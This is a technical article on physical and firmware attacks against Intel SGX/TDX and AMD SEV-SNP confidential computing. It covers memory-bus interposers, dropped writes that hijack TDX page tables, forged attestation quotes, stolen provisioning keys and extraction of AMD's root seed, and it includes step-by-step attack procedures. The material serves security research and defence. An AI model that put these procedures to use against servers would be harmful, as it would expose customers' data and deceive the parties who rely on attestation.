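BadRAM achieved far less on Intel machines. *When Memory Lies* reports that against the original SGX, it revealed only which memory locations an enclave was writing to. The tree of codes would have detected any old data the attackers put back. Neither TDX nor the later version of SGX for large servers has such a tree, but Intel had expected aliasing attacks on both. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two defences that were already in place. Intel's servers check for aliases at boot, and they use spare bits in the memory, next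 to those for error correction, to mark data that belongs to an enclave or a TDX virtual machine. If ordinary software reaches marked data through another address, the processor can detect the mismatch.

SEV-SNP lacked a check for memory aliases, and AMD added one after the researchers reported BadRAM. A simple version of such a check would have the firmware write a distinctive value to one address and look for it at others where it should not appear. AMD did not change its encryption, so an attacker who could create an alias without failing the check could replay old data again.

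### Aliases that appear after boot

The KU Leuven group did this in 2025 with Battering RAM. They replaced the falsified module with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and an ordinary memory module. During boot, the interposer passes every address through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases. The attacker later switches it to redirecting chosen addresses to other memory cells. The group puts the cost at under 50 euros.

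SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the researchers could read and write any SGX-protected memory in plaintext on Intel servers. It also reports that they broke attestation again on fully patched AMD servers by replaying the measurement from an earlier launch.

Much of the difference comes from the manufacturers' choice of keys. SGX enclaves share one memory key, so ciphertext saved from a victim's page decrypts correctly for any other enclave that occupies the same physical address. An attacker can run their own enclave at that address, put the saved ciphertext in its memory and let the processor decrypt it. They can also save ciphertext from their own enclave and put it in the victim's memory for the victim to read. Intel's ownership marks do not prevent this, because they separate enclave memory from ordinary memory and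 both pages belong to enclaves.

The same method would fail between two SEV-SNP virtual machines because each has its own key, so the victim's ciphertext would decrypt to noise in the attacker's machine. The attacker can still write old ciphertext back to its original location, where it decrypts correctly. The most valuable target for this replay is the measurement.

On SGX, Battering RAM lets attackers have the processor decrypt any block for them, although they still don't learn the memory key. WireTap, the passive attack on the same generation of servers, let attackers recognise only the values in their dictionary.

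SecurityWeek reports that the researchers told both companies about the flaw in February 2025 and published their findings in September, and that no software or firmware update can fix it. Repeating the alias check while the machine runs would help little, because the attacker could switch the aliases off whenever a check was due. AMD offers no mitigation in its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* because it considers the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

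The researchers had not broken TDX, which gives each virtual machine its own key and marks protected data. Their interposer worked only with DDR4, although they expected that a more advanced one could attack DDR5.

### Writes that never arrive

DDRop, which the researchers disclosed in September 2026, closed both gaps. Its interposer stops selected writes from taking effect, so the old data stays in the memory cell and the processor later reads it as if the update had arrived. DDR5's redesigned command format makes redirecting addresses impractical, so DDRop does not use aliases.

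A DDR5 memory module that receives a damaged command discards it and alerts the processor, which can then resend the command. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that deliberately damages a write command and suppresses the alert. The module discards the write, and the processor continues as though the write had succeeded.

A dropped write has the same effect as a replay, but the attacker doesn't need to copy anything or put it back. In the PIN example, the attacker would let the program store a count of zero and then drop every later update. The encryption engine accepts the old ciphertext because it produced that ciphertext itself for that address.

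The parts for one device cost 159 dollars in a batch of ten, not counting design work and assembly. The researchers have released the board designs, firmware and attack code, so a later attacker could skip most of the design work. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5 servers and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. *REFault* (2025) had already described a low-cost interposer that altered DDR5 commands on ordinary computers. It used the device to switch off the commands that refresh memory cells, to study how easily repeated access to one part of a memory chip corrupts data nearby.

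### How a dropped write takes over TDX's page tables

A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical addresses in memory. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor maintains such a table for each virtual machine and can map any address to any physical location. Under TDX, trusted Intel firmware called the TDX module manages the tables for each virtual machine's private memory and keeps them in main memory, encrypted with that machine's key. The hypervisor can request changes but cannot write the entries itself.

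Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and a confidential virtual machine of their own.

1. The attacker arranges for a page of physical memory to contain ciphertext that will decrypt, under the key of their own virtual machine, into page-table entries of their choosing.
2. The hypervisor hands this page to the TDX module as space for a new page table. This is a routine request.
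3. The TDX module writes empty entries over the whole page, so that the new table starts out blank.
4. The interposer drops those writes. The page keeps its earlier contents, and the processor treats them as a valid table.

The attacker's virtual machine can now map its own addresses to any physical address in the server, including memory that belongs to other customers or to the TDX module. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this step as fully deterministic. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. The TDX module works correctly except that it treats the page as blank because it has just blanked it.

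The processor decrypts memory with the key of the virtual machine making the request, so an attacker who can access the physical address of another customer's data still sees only noise. The researchers dealt with this in two ways, depending on whose key protected the target.

### Switching on a victim's debug mode

TDX has a debug mode, in which the hypervisor may read a virtual machine's memory in plaintext. It exists for developers, and a flag in the virtual machine's control data keeps it off in production. That control data is in main memory, under the victim's key $K_V$. The attacker can overwrite it, but only through their own virtual machine, which encrypts with a different key $K_A$. If the attacker writes $X$, then the TDX module later reads

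$$X' = \mathrm{Dec}_{K_V}\big(\mathrm{Enc}_{K_A}(X)\big)$$

Since the keys don't match, $X'$ is effectively random, and the attacker can't choose it. But the attacker only needs one bit of it, the debug flag, to be 1, which happens half of the time. If an attempt fails, the attacker tries a different value of $X$, since the same value would produce the same $X'$. After $m$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is $1 - 2^{-m}$, or about 97% after five.

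Once the flag is on, the hypervisor uses the official debugging interface to copy the victim's memory in decrypted form. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext of the control data, which they saved beforehand. The victim keeps running without detecting the attack, and its attestation status does not change.

The researchers showed this case only in TDX's default mode, which relies on ownership marks and so does not distinguish one TDX virtual machine from another. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode would detect that the data had been written under the wrong key.

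### Forging the measurement of an attacker's machine

The optional mode does not prevent the other attack, in which the attacker tampers only with their own virtual machine. They launch one that contains a back door. The TDX module measures the machine and stores the result in the machine's control data, which is encrypted with the machine's key. The attacker has already mapped this memory into the same virtual machine, so whatever they write there is encrypted with the same key and decrypts correctly. They replace the launch measurement with the one a customer expects. On request, the TDX module puts the false measurement into a valid report.

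A hospital that rented this machine and checked the report would find a genuine signature, an up-to-date processor and the expected measurement. It would then release its patient records to a virtual machine that passes everything on to the attacker.

This forgery is more flexible than the ones on AMD servers. BadRAM and Battering RAM put back a measurement that the Secure Processor had computed earlier, whereas DDRop's attacker can write in any value, including the measurement of software that has never run on the server. DDRop also leaves every secret key secret. Intel's own firmware reports the false measurement, whereas the attackers in TEE.fail stole a key and signed reports themselves.

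Firmware might be able to catch this trick. If the TDX module cleared a page, flushed it from the cache and read it back from memory, it would find the attacker's entries instead of blanks. But each check takes time, and the module would have to repeat it for every write on which its security depends. The check also would not protect the customer's own data, which the virtual machine writes constantly and without supervision. It is weaker still against an interposer that redirects addresses, because the attacker can change the destination between the check and the next use.

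### Missing writes on AMD servers

De Meulemeester and colleagues state that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, but they claim forged attestation only for Intel's TDX. The design of AMD's SEV-SNP probably explains the difference. AMD lets the hypervisor control the page tables that assign physical memory and uses the Reverse Map Table to check the result. An attacker on an AMD server therefore gains nothing from an attack that puts false entries in those page tables, since they can already write the entries themselves and the check still applies.

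Losing a write can still be serious for the software inside the virtual machine. For example, a login program might write "refused" for one session over the "accepted" it stored for the previous one. If that write is lost, the program may let the wrong person in. In 2024, another group showed that a hypervisor could cause such losses on SEV-SNP without any device, with a processor instruction that discards cached data before it reaches memory.

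*Mior* (2026), published ten days before the news of DDRop, shows that AMD's protection also depends on writes reaching memory. The attack targets the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries requests between its parts and the memory. When the server starts, the Secure Processor sets up the Reverse Map Table. The attackers change the routing so that the Secure Processor's reads and writes go to a device they control instead of to memory. The Secure Processor's set-up checks succeed because the device handles both the writes and the reads that follow, but critical protections in memory remain uninitialised. A hostile hypervisor can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports.

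*Mior* needs only software, so locking the server room does not stop it. However, the routing is set by configuration, which AMD could in principle check more strictly, whereas no setting inside the chip can prevent a write from being lost between the processor and the memory module.

### Recording traffic and changing it

A passive interposer records traffic on the bus, and an active one alters it. The table compares the devices researchers have used to attack current TEEs.

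| | WireTap and TEE.fail | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Passive | Active | Active |
| Memory | DDR4 (WireTap), DDR5 (TEE.fail) | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost | Under $1,000 each | About $50 | $159 in parts |
| Effect on traffic | Records it | Redirects addresses | Drops writes |
| Main result on Intel | Attestation keys | Plaintext access to SGX memory | Plaintext of TDX memory, forged measurements |
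| Main result on AMD | Signing keys in customers' software (TEE.fail) | Replayed launch measurement | Interference with virtual machines |

Devices for active attacks are more powerful than those for passive attacks, yet they cost less. A passive attacker has to capture a fast stream of data without errors and store it for analysis, which is why WireTap and TEE.fail needed logic analysers and slowed the memory down. An active attacker does not need to record anything. DDRop is a board of switches with a small controller, and it has to act only at the few moments when a particular write crosses the bus. The processor itself decrypts the data or signs the report, so the device does not have to.

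The difference in size affects where someone could use the devices. Passive equipment is bulky and has to stay connected while the victim runs. An attacker who owns the server can easily arrange this, but the equipment would be conspicuous in someone else's data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop takes minutes to install and that the attacker can then do everything else in software. They suggest that a technician could install it during maintenance, or someone could do so during shipping. A police force or government could also compel the operator to allow access.

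Neither active nor passive devices are easy to detect remotely. Slowing the memory leaves a trace in the machine's settings that a suspicious operator could look for, but DDRop runs at the full speed of DDR5. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can work without leaving a trace. An active device could crash the machine by dropping or redirecting the wrong request. A passive device does not alter the data, and its owner can record for as long as they like.

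Attackers can still use passive devices to steal an attestation key, after which they no longer need the server. Freshness protection would not stop this theft or the recording of addresses by Lee and colleagues, because neither changes the contents of memory. It would stop Battering RAM's replays and DDRop's dropped writes, provided the processor checked every read against a record that the attacker could not also roll back.

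## What integrity and freshness would cost in a large server

The first SGX processors, which Intel built for PCs, used counters to keep such a record. Intel dropped the counters to avoid their overhead when it moved SGX to large servers, and the attacks on current servers exploit their absence. Whether Intel's choice was reasonable depends on how much overhead the counters would add in a machine with a terabyte of memory.

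### The counter tree in the first SGX

Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes the circuit that Intel added to the memory controller. It works on blocks of 64 bytes, the unit in which the processor exchanges data with memory. Each block has a 56-bit counter, called its version, which changes at every write. To encrypt a block, the engine runs the address $a$ and the version $v$ through AES and combines the output with the data. For each of the block's four 16-byte pieces $P_j$,

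$$C_j = P_j \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(a, j, v)$$

Because the version is one of the inputs, a ciphertext that an attacker records for a dictionary will not recur.

The engine also computes a 56-bit authentication tag from the ciphertext, the address and the version. The processor can't hold all the versions, so they go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old version along with the old data and tag. To prevent this, the engine packs eight versions into a 64-byte line and adds a tag for the line, which it computes using a counter one level up. It packs and tags those counters the same way, eight to a line, and repeats this at each level up to the top counters, called the root, which stay on the chip.

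Suppose the program that counts wrong PIN guesses has a count with version 41, and the on-chip counter above it is at 300. Nine more guesses bring them to 50 and 309. The attacker then restores the old count, its tag, the line containing version 41 and that line's tag. The count matches its tag because both are old. But the engine checks the line of versions using the on-chip counter, and this check fails because the counter is now 309 and the line's old tag was computed with 300. In a taller tree, the attacker can restore more levels but still can't reach the root. The engine detects a dropped write the same way, because the root advances whether or not the write reaches memory.

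After a failed check, the engine discards the data and stops serving memory. The machine hangs until someone reboots it, and the engine then generates new keys, so an attacker gets one guess at a tag per boot. Gueron calculates that a successful forgery would take about two million years, even at one attempt every millisecond. Running a counter through all its values would take at least eight years of continuous writing.

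Intel's Gueron warned in 2016 that, without this protection, an attacker could record the memory of a forged enclave, load the legitimate enclave and then replace its code with the recorded code. The processor would then report the legitimate identity while running the forged code. The attacks on attestation described above achieve the same result by leaving the forged software in place and changing its measurement.

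### The arithmetic of a terabyte

In an idealised eight-way tree, the bottom level has one counter for each block of data, and each higher level has one counter for each line of the level below. The levels end when a single line remains, which the processor keeps on the chip. For $M$ bytes of protected memory, the number of levels is

$$L = \left\lceil \log_8 \frac{M}{64} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Chuang and colleagues describe the change of design as a move from 512 MB of encrypted memory to 1 TB. The smaller figure is $2^{29}$ bytes, or $2^{23}$ blocks. Since each level divides the count by $2^3$, the tree needs $23/3$ levels, rounded up to 8. (Intel's figure of 256 MB for earlier servers also gives 8.) A terabyte has $2^{34}$ blocks and needs 12 levels. The table adds the storage, using the proportions of Gueron's engine.

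| Protected data | Levels of counters | Versions and data tags | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 MB | 7 | 24 MB | 1.7 MB |
| 512 MB | 8 | 128 MB | 9 MB |
| 512 GB | 11 | 128 GB | 9 GB |
| 1 TB | 12 | 256 GB | 18 GB |

Almost all of the storage goes to the bottom of the tree. Versions and data tags each take an eighth as much space as the data, whatever the size of the memory, while all the higher levels together add less than 2%. A cloud company that sells memory by the gigabyte would be unable to sell about a fifth of its installed memory.

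The higher levels mainly add delay. When the processor needs a block that isn't in its cache, it may have to fetch one line from every level stored in memory. Gueron's engine holds 384 counters on the chip, so only four of its seven levels are in memory. A full check of one read touches six lines in memory: the data, the line with its tag and four lines of counters. With the same number of counters on the chip, a terabyte would need nine levels in memory, and a read could touch eleven lines. Writes take longer because the engine has to verify the old counters before it changes one. Without that check, if an attacker had altered a neighbouring counter in the same line, the new tag would cover the altered value.

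These are worst cases. The engine has a small on-chip cache for counters, and it stops checking at the first counter it finds there, because an attacker cannot alter anything on the chip. If it finds the version itself in the cache, it fetches only the data and the tag. Gueron ran a program that plays Go on ten input files and measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%.

That average is a poor guide to the slowdown on large servers. To isolate the engine's overhead, Gueron chose a test that fitted entirely into the protected region. Even in that test, the slowdown varied with how often the program missed the processor's cache, which was 549 million times for one input and 979 million for another. A database spread over hundreds of gigabytes would miss more often, and the processor would seldom find the versions it needed in the counter cache, because the versions for a terabyte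 of memory take up 128 GB.

Stopping only passive devices would add less overhead. Storing versions without a tree above them would make the ciphertext differ at every write. This would take an eighth more memory and one extra access when the version isn't cached. An active device could still roll the versions back.

Wider trees have fewer levels. If 64 counters shared each line, a terabyte would need 6 levels rather than 12, but each counter would have less than a byte. A counter that small would overflow after at most a couple of hundred writes, and the engine would then have to re-encrypt the data that depended on it. Gueron notes that blocks could also be larger, with one tag covering several lines of data, which saves memory but is somewhat slower.

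### Why Intel removed the tree

Johnson and colleagues, the Intel engineers who described the server version of SGX, explain that customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which challenged the assumption that an enclave needs little memory. The engineers considered two ways to protect more memory. The first was to store more counters on the chip, but protected memory grows only in proportion to that storage. At Gueron's ratio of 3 KB for 96 MB, a terabyte would need about 32 MB on the chip. The second was to add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies the protected memory by eight and requires another memory access. Intel also says in a support article that the tree uses space on the chip and "doesn't expand easily".

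Johnson and colleagues say that numerous studies had found slowdowns in programs that use SGX memory heavily, and they attribute these to the bandwidth needed to fetch the tree. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each access. They also wanted to spare server owners from having to store the tree, and they call the result a trade-off between performance and security.

They then had to replace the tree's protection against software attacks. Among the attacks they list as stopped by the old engine is one in which software changes a memory module's settings so that writes do not persist, an effect DDRop later produced with a circuit board. Another is aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cell. They added the ownership marks to protect against aliases that ordinary software could use. They write that no hardware they could add would detect, while the machine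 runs, that two protected addresses lead to the same cell, so trusted firmware checks for this only at boot.

By contrast, the same design protects the link between two processors with counter-based encryption, integrity checks and replay protection. This adds much less overhead than it would for memory, because both ends of the link can count messages, and a missing or repeated message makes their counts differ. A memory module keeps no count, and the processor may read a block hours after writing it, so the processor has to track the current version of every block separately.

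The Battering RAM researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), describe the same tradeoff, saying that Intel and AMD omit freshness checks "in favor of larger protected memory sizes". Intel had documented the consequences four years earlier in the comparison by Johnson and colleagues. A note in that comparison also limits the secrecy to attackers who see the ciphertext only once.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

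TDX can run with either of two kinds of memory protection, which Intel (2026) sets out in a technical paper on confidential computing.

In logical integrity mode, the default that DDRop's debug-mode attack relied on, each 64-byte line has one extra bit, the ownership mark. The processor sets it when it writes the line with a key reserved for TDX and clears it when it writes with any other key. If a confidential virtual machine reads a line whose mark is clear, it gets a fixed pattern and an error signal instead of data. If the hypervisor reads a line whose mark is set, it also gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. The mode detects when ordinary software has written to protected memory. It does not check the contents cryptographically, so it does not detect bits that someone changed on the bus, or data that one confidential virtual machine wrote over another's.

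Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit authentication tag (Intel's paper also gives 29 bits). The processor uses a secret key to compute the tag from the ciphertext, the ownership mark and the encryption tweak, which depends on the address and the virtual machine's key. A read therefore fails if someone has altered the line, moved it from another address or written it under another virtual machine's key. The mode also catches errors that malicious software causes by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells.

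| Event | First SGX | TDX, logical | TDX, cryptographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software writes to protected memory | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A device alters ciphertext on the bus | Detected | Not detected | Detected |
| Data arrives from another virtual machine's key | Does not arise | Not detected | Detected |
| A device restores old data with its old tag | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |

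Intel stores the tag in the memory's error-correction bits, which travel with the data anyway, so it takes no ordinary memory or additional bandwidth, unlike the separate data tags in the first SGX. This leaves fewer bits for correcting errors, which reduces reliability. The tag is also shorter than the old 56-bit tag, so a random forgery passes once in about 268 million attempts rather than once in $7 \times 10^{16}$.

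The tag is computed without a counter, so an old line with its old tag passes the check. Intel therefore lists replay protection against physical attacks as "No" for both modes, and integrity against physical attacks as "Partial" for the cryptographic mode. Neither mode changes the encryption, so dictionaries work equally well against both.

### Whether existing servers can be repaired

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the encryption engine. They cite no other source for this, and Intel would have to pay for a recall if it were thought responsible, but its published design supports the statement. The engine is a circuit in the direct path between the caches and the memory. For each key, software can choose to encrypt with that key, encrypt with the machine's general key, or not encrypt. None of these settings adds a counter. Replay protection would also need on-chip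 storage for the root of the integrity tree and circuitry to walk the tree.

Changing the encryption key frequently would also produce new ciphertexts. But TEE.fail recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation, so the processor would have to change the encryption key and re-encrypt the affected memory in the middle of a signature.

Owners of servers that support cryptographic integrity can switch it on, which would stop DDRop's debug-mode attack but not its forged measurements. Intel recommends masking data in software to counter dictionaries, as the tools described earlier do. It adds that a mask that stays the same from one write to the next only makes the dictionary larger. This advice leaves each program's developers to make up for the missing counters.

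### Proposals for new hardware

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes avoiding the tree by putting security logic on the memory module's error-correction chip. With logic at both ends, the memory bus can have the kind of protection that Intel gives the link between processors, and the processor doesn't need a counter for every block. But memory makers would have to build the new chips, and the processor would need a way to recognise a genuine one. The chip would also become a target, because it is outside the processor package, where an attacker can remove it.

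A processor could also use a tree to protect only its most sensitive memory. Page tables need eight bytes for each 4 KB page, so the tables for a terabyte of memory take about 2 GB. Gueron's tree could cover that with two more levels and no additional on-chip storage. If the protected region also held the control data of virtual machines and Intel's signing enclaves, the tree would block both the theft of Intel's attestation key through the bus and DDRop's takeover of the page tables. Customers' own data would remain exposed. Johnson and colleagues note that Intel did not design SGX around a single form of memory protection, and that the way a processor describes its protected regions to software allows for other forms.

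Neither Intel nor AMD has committed to anything of this kind in its published responses to the attacks. In its paper, revised in April 2026, Intel says future processors may support additional encryption modes but doesn't name one. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that scales without giving up the old guarantees, and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

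As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and notes that Intel discontinued SGX on PCs partly because of its performance. Sakurai proposes leaving the encryption as it is and having organisations certify which machines they manage, so that a customer can refuse a server that an attacker might have opened.

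## Attestation keys and what one stolen key can forge

An attacker who reads a server's memory learns its customers' secrets, but one who steals its attestation key can also deceive people who have never used the server. Many verifiers accept a report from any genuine, up-to-date processor, so one processor's key is enough to sign false reports that all of them would accept. The attacker no longer needs the server and could sign the reports on a laptop. How much they can forge depends on the key's place in the manufacturer's chain of keys.

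### From Intel's root key to the quote

Intel's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each server's provisioning certification key (PCK). A server has only one PCK, even if it has several processors. The private half of the PCK stays on the server in the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel program that runs under SGX. The enclave computes the key from secrets in the processor and the versions of the microcode and the enclave, so an update to either produces a new PCK.

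The Quoting Enclave signs quotes with an attestation key that it creates, not with the PCK. It has the Provisioning Certification Enclave certify this key by signing a short statement with the PCK. The statement contains the Quoting Enclave's identity and version and a hash of the new public key.

Each quote comes with this chain of signatures. If the hospital from the earlier example rented an Intel server, it would first check that Intel had certified the PCK. It would then check that the PCK had signed the statement, that the statement described Intel's own Quoting Enclave, and that the hash in it matched the attestation key. Next it would check the attestation key's signature on the quote, which contains the measurement and the hospital's random number. Finally, it would look up the version numbers in Intel's published list, with a status for each combination of versions. The highest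 status is UpToDate.

| Key | Where it is | What it signs | Who took it | What a thief can forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root and intermediate keys | At Intel | Certificates for PCKs | Nobody | Quotes from any number of invented processors |
| PCK | Provisioning Certification Enclave | Statements about attestation keys | TEE.fail | SGX and TDX quotes from one processor |
| Attestation key | Quoting Enclave | Quotes | WireTap | SGX quotes from one processor |

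The WireTap attackers could sign any SGX quote with the stolen attestation key, but each quote had to include a PCK-signed statement about the server's real Quoting Enclave, and they couldn't alter that statement. If Intel released a repaired Quoting Enclave and listed the old version as out of date, verifiers could recognise quotes made with the stolen key by the old version number in the statement.

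TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is one link above the attestation key and signs the statement that certifies it. With the PCK, Chuang and colleagues could write that statement themselves, with any version number and the hash of any public key, and they certified attestation keys that no Quoting Enclave had created. To counter this, Intel would have to repair the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which would give every server a new PCK, and verifiers would have to refuse the old ones. Masking the enclave's data in software might then protect the new keys from a passive device, but not from Battering RAM, which made the processor decrypt SGX memory on DDR4 servers and could expose the masks along with the data.

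### Why TDX depends on SGX

A TDX server needs SGX to sign a quote. When a confidential virtual machine asks for a report, the processor produces one with an authentication code computed using a secret that never leaves the processor. Only that processor can check the code, so a remote party such as a hospital cannot verify the report. The host therefore passes the report to a Quoting Enclave for TDX, which runs under SGX. The enclave has the processor check the code and then signs the report as a quote. The PCK certifies that enclave's attestation key too, and Chuang and colleagues call the Provisioning Certification Enclave "a single source of trust" for both technologies.

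An attacker can therefore forge TDX quotes without attacking a TDX virtual machine. The separate memory key that TDX gives each virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the enclaves that produce TDX quotes use the shared SGX memory key.

### A quote for a virtual machine that never existed

Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen PCK to forge any TDX quote on any computer, without a TEE. They forged one with measurements that no real virtual machine could have, and the quote verified as UpToDate. A genuine measurement is a 384-bit hash, and nobody knows how to write software that hashes to a chosen value.

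A careful hospital would reject that particular quote, because the measurement isn't the one it expects. An attacker who wanted the patient records would instead copy in the measurement of the software the hospital meant to run. None of the hospital's other checks would reveal the forgery:

- Intel really did issue the PCK's certificate, for a real processor.
- The PCK's signature on the statement is valid, and the attackers have copied the identity of Intel's Quoting Enclave into it.
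- The PCK's certificate lists current microcode, because the researchers took the key from a server with UpToDate status. The version of the TDX module, Intel's trusted firmware, is in a part of the quote that the attackers write.
- The hospital's random number is there, because the attackers received it and signed it with everything else.

The hospital would then encrypt its secrets with a public key that the attackers had put in the quote. A stricter verifier could not detect the forgery from the same evidence, since a genuine server could have sent every byte of it. UpToDate status shows only that a processor has the updates Intel requires, and no update removes the deterministic encryption that exposed the key.

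The DDRop method of De Meulemeester and colleagues forges a measurement without stealing a key, but the attacker needs the server for every false report. An attacker with a stolen PCK can keep forging reports without the server until verifiers stop accepting the key.

### What the thefts meant for blockchain networks

Chuang and colleagues examined several systems that rely on TEEs. They acted as a dishonest operator, whom the TEE is supposed to restrain, using a server they controlled. They demonstrated the attacks without stealing from users.

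BuilderNet handles millions of dollars in value each month. Its operators assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks and choose their order. An operator who could see the transactions beforehand could profit by trading ahead of them, which is called front-running. For example, if a customer was about to buy a large amount of a token trading at 100 dollars, the operator could buy some first, let the customer's order push the price to 105 dollars, and sell. BuilderNet uses TDX to hide the transactions from operators. The researchers showed that an operator with forged quotes could extract the system's configuration secrets and front-run its users undetected.

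They also tested dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala for running existing software under TDX with few changes. All applications built on dstack rely on the same TDX quotes, so the forgeries defeated the protection of all of them. They demonstrated this on two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both ran without a TEE but passed TDX attestation with forged quotes and Nvidia's attestation with a GPU report borrowed from another computer.

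Secret, the network for confidential contracts, was vulnerable for a different reason. Its validators, the machines that process its transactions, all hold the same master key inside their enclaves. The researchers obtained this key using the private key they had read off the memory bus of their own node. They could also have forged a quote, joined as a new validator and received the master key. One compromised node could therefore expose confidential contracts across the whole network, whose tokens had a market value of $57 million. Since blockchains preserve old transactions, a thief could also decrypt past ones if the same master key had protected them.

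WireTap had already described attacks on Secret, Phala and Crust. Crust pays its members to store files and relies on enclaves to report accurately what each member stores. A stolen attestation key therefore threatens Crust's accounting rather than its secrecy, because a member who has one could claim payment for files that don't exist.

### AMD's chain and its version numbers

AMD's chain is shorter because the chip's certified attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), signs the report directly. The Secure Processor keeps this key off the memory bus, so TEE.fail did not obtain it.

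The signing keys that TEE.fail took from software in a customer's virtual machine can still matter to attestation. If the hospital's virtual machine signs its connections with the private key that matches its report, an attacker who extracts that key can pose as that machine to anyone who has accepted the report. But the attacker can't produce a report for another machine or for different software with that key.

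AMD ties the VCEK to the firmware version so that a chip running old, vulnerable firmware cannot pass for an updated one. The program that starts the Secure Processor, which AMD fixes in the chip at manufacture, puts the chip's fused secret, the root seed, through a hash function $H$ repeatedly:

$$S_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad S_{i-1} = H(S_i)$$

Firmware with version number $c$ receives a value computed from $S_c$. Hashing the root seed 247 times gives $S_8$, and hashing it 246 times gives $S_9$. Someone with $S_9$ can hash it once to get $S_8$, but can't go from $S_8$ to $S_9, because nobody can run the hash backwards. On the EPYC 7003 series, AMD repeats the procedure for the Secure Processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode, so the final key depends on all three versions.

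An attacker who takes over firmware version 8 can forge attestation reports for version 8 and earlier, but not for version 9. AMD can fix the flaw in version 9, and verifiers can then reject reports from older versions. AMD's certificate service needs time to issue certificates after an update, so according to Asad and colleagues, a chip may run new firmware while still signing with the old version's key. Each attestation report lists both versions, and verifiers should apply their minimum to the version whose key signed the report.

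### Forgeries that a firmware update can stop

*Mior*, the software attack that reroutes the Secure Processor's memory traffic, also produced forged AMD reports. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich sent the traffic to a graphics card. The entries left uninitialised included the one that protects the Reverse Map Table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the table's protections.

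In one test, the researchers switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine whose settings forbade it, then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the Secure Processor signed reports describing the harmless one. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding was on in both tests and did not prevent either attack.

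The attacker has to control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's start-up firmware. The researchers modified the BIOS to leave the memory-routing settings unlocked. An ordinary cloud tenant couldn't do this, but the server's operator could, and AMD tells its customers not to trust the hypervisor or the BIOS. The researchers ran the attack on one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable but couldn't change the BIOS on theirs.

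*Mior* followed two related attacks on the same start-up procedure. In *RMPocalypse*, Schlüter and Shinde (2025) showed that overwriting 8 bytes of the table during setup compromised the whole table, and they also forged attestation values. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected traffic inside the processor to similar effect. AMD's fix for *FABRICKED* did not stop *Mior*, which exploits a separate flaw.

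AMD responded to *Mior* with new SEV firmware, dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. A dishonest operator can decline to install the update, so it protects customers only if their verifiers reject older versions. Verifiers can rely on the reported version because *Mior* doesn't expose the signing key, and a chip running old firmware can't sign with the new version's key. The newest report format also lists which fixes are active.

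Updates work less well against an interposer, because someone recording the memory bus can install every update Intel issues and then extract the new key, unless the update changes what the signing enclave writes to memory.

### Two routes to AMD's root seed

AMD's repairs depend on the root seed staying secret. Anyone who steals it can compute the signing key for every firmware version, past and future, so refusing old versions no longer stops forged reports. Before SEV-SNP, AMD's chips signed reports with the same key for every firmware version. In 2019, Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that an attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to extract that key, and forge reports for any version. AMD responded by introducing the VCEK.

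*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* summarises a physical attack that Buhren and three colleagues found in 2021. When the Secure Processor starts, it checks AMD's signature on the firmware before loading it. The researchers disturbed the chip's supply voltage during this check, a technique called voltage glitching, and the processor accepted their own firmware. They gave this firmware the highest possible version number, 255. That version is at the top of the chain, so the firmware received a secret from which they could derive the keys for all lower versions. The attack worked on chips from Zen 1 to Zen 3, the generation that includes the first EPYC processors with SEV-SNP.

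Physical access was enough to forge AMD attestation reports four years before TEE.fail. The attack required access to the chip's voltage supply but not to the memory bus, and the server's owner controls both.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* recovered the same secret in 2026 without touching the hardware, on an EPYC 7413 from the 7003 series. Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor. The code couldn't read the fuses that hold the root seed, because the chip blocks reads early in start-up, but AMD had not blocked writes. A fuse can change only from 0 to 1, so the researchers could set one bit to 1, restart the server and check whether its VCEK had changed. The VCEK would change only if the bit had been 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the seed.

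By the end, every bit of the seed on the chip is 1, so the chip presumably can no longer sign a report that matches its AMD certificate. The attacker still can, because the attacker recorded the original seed, and AMD certified the key derived from it.

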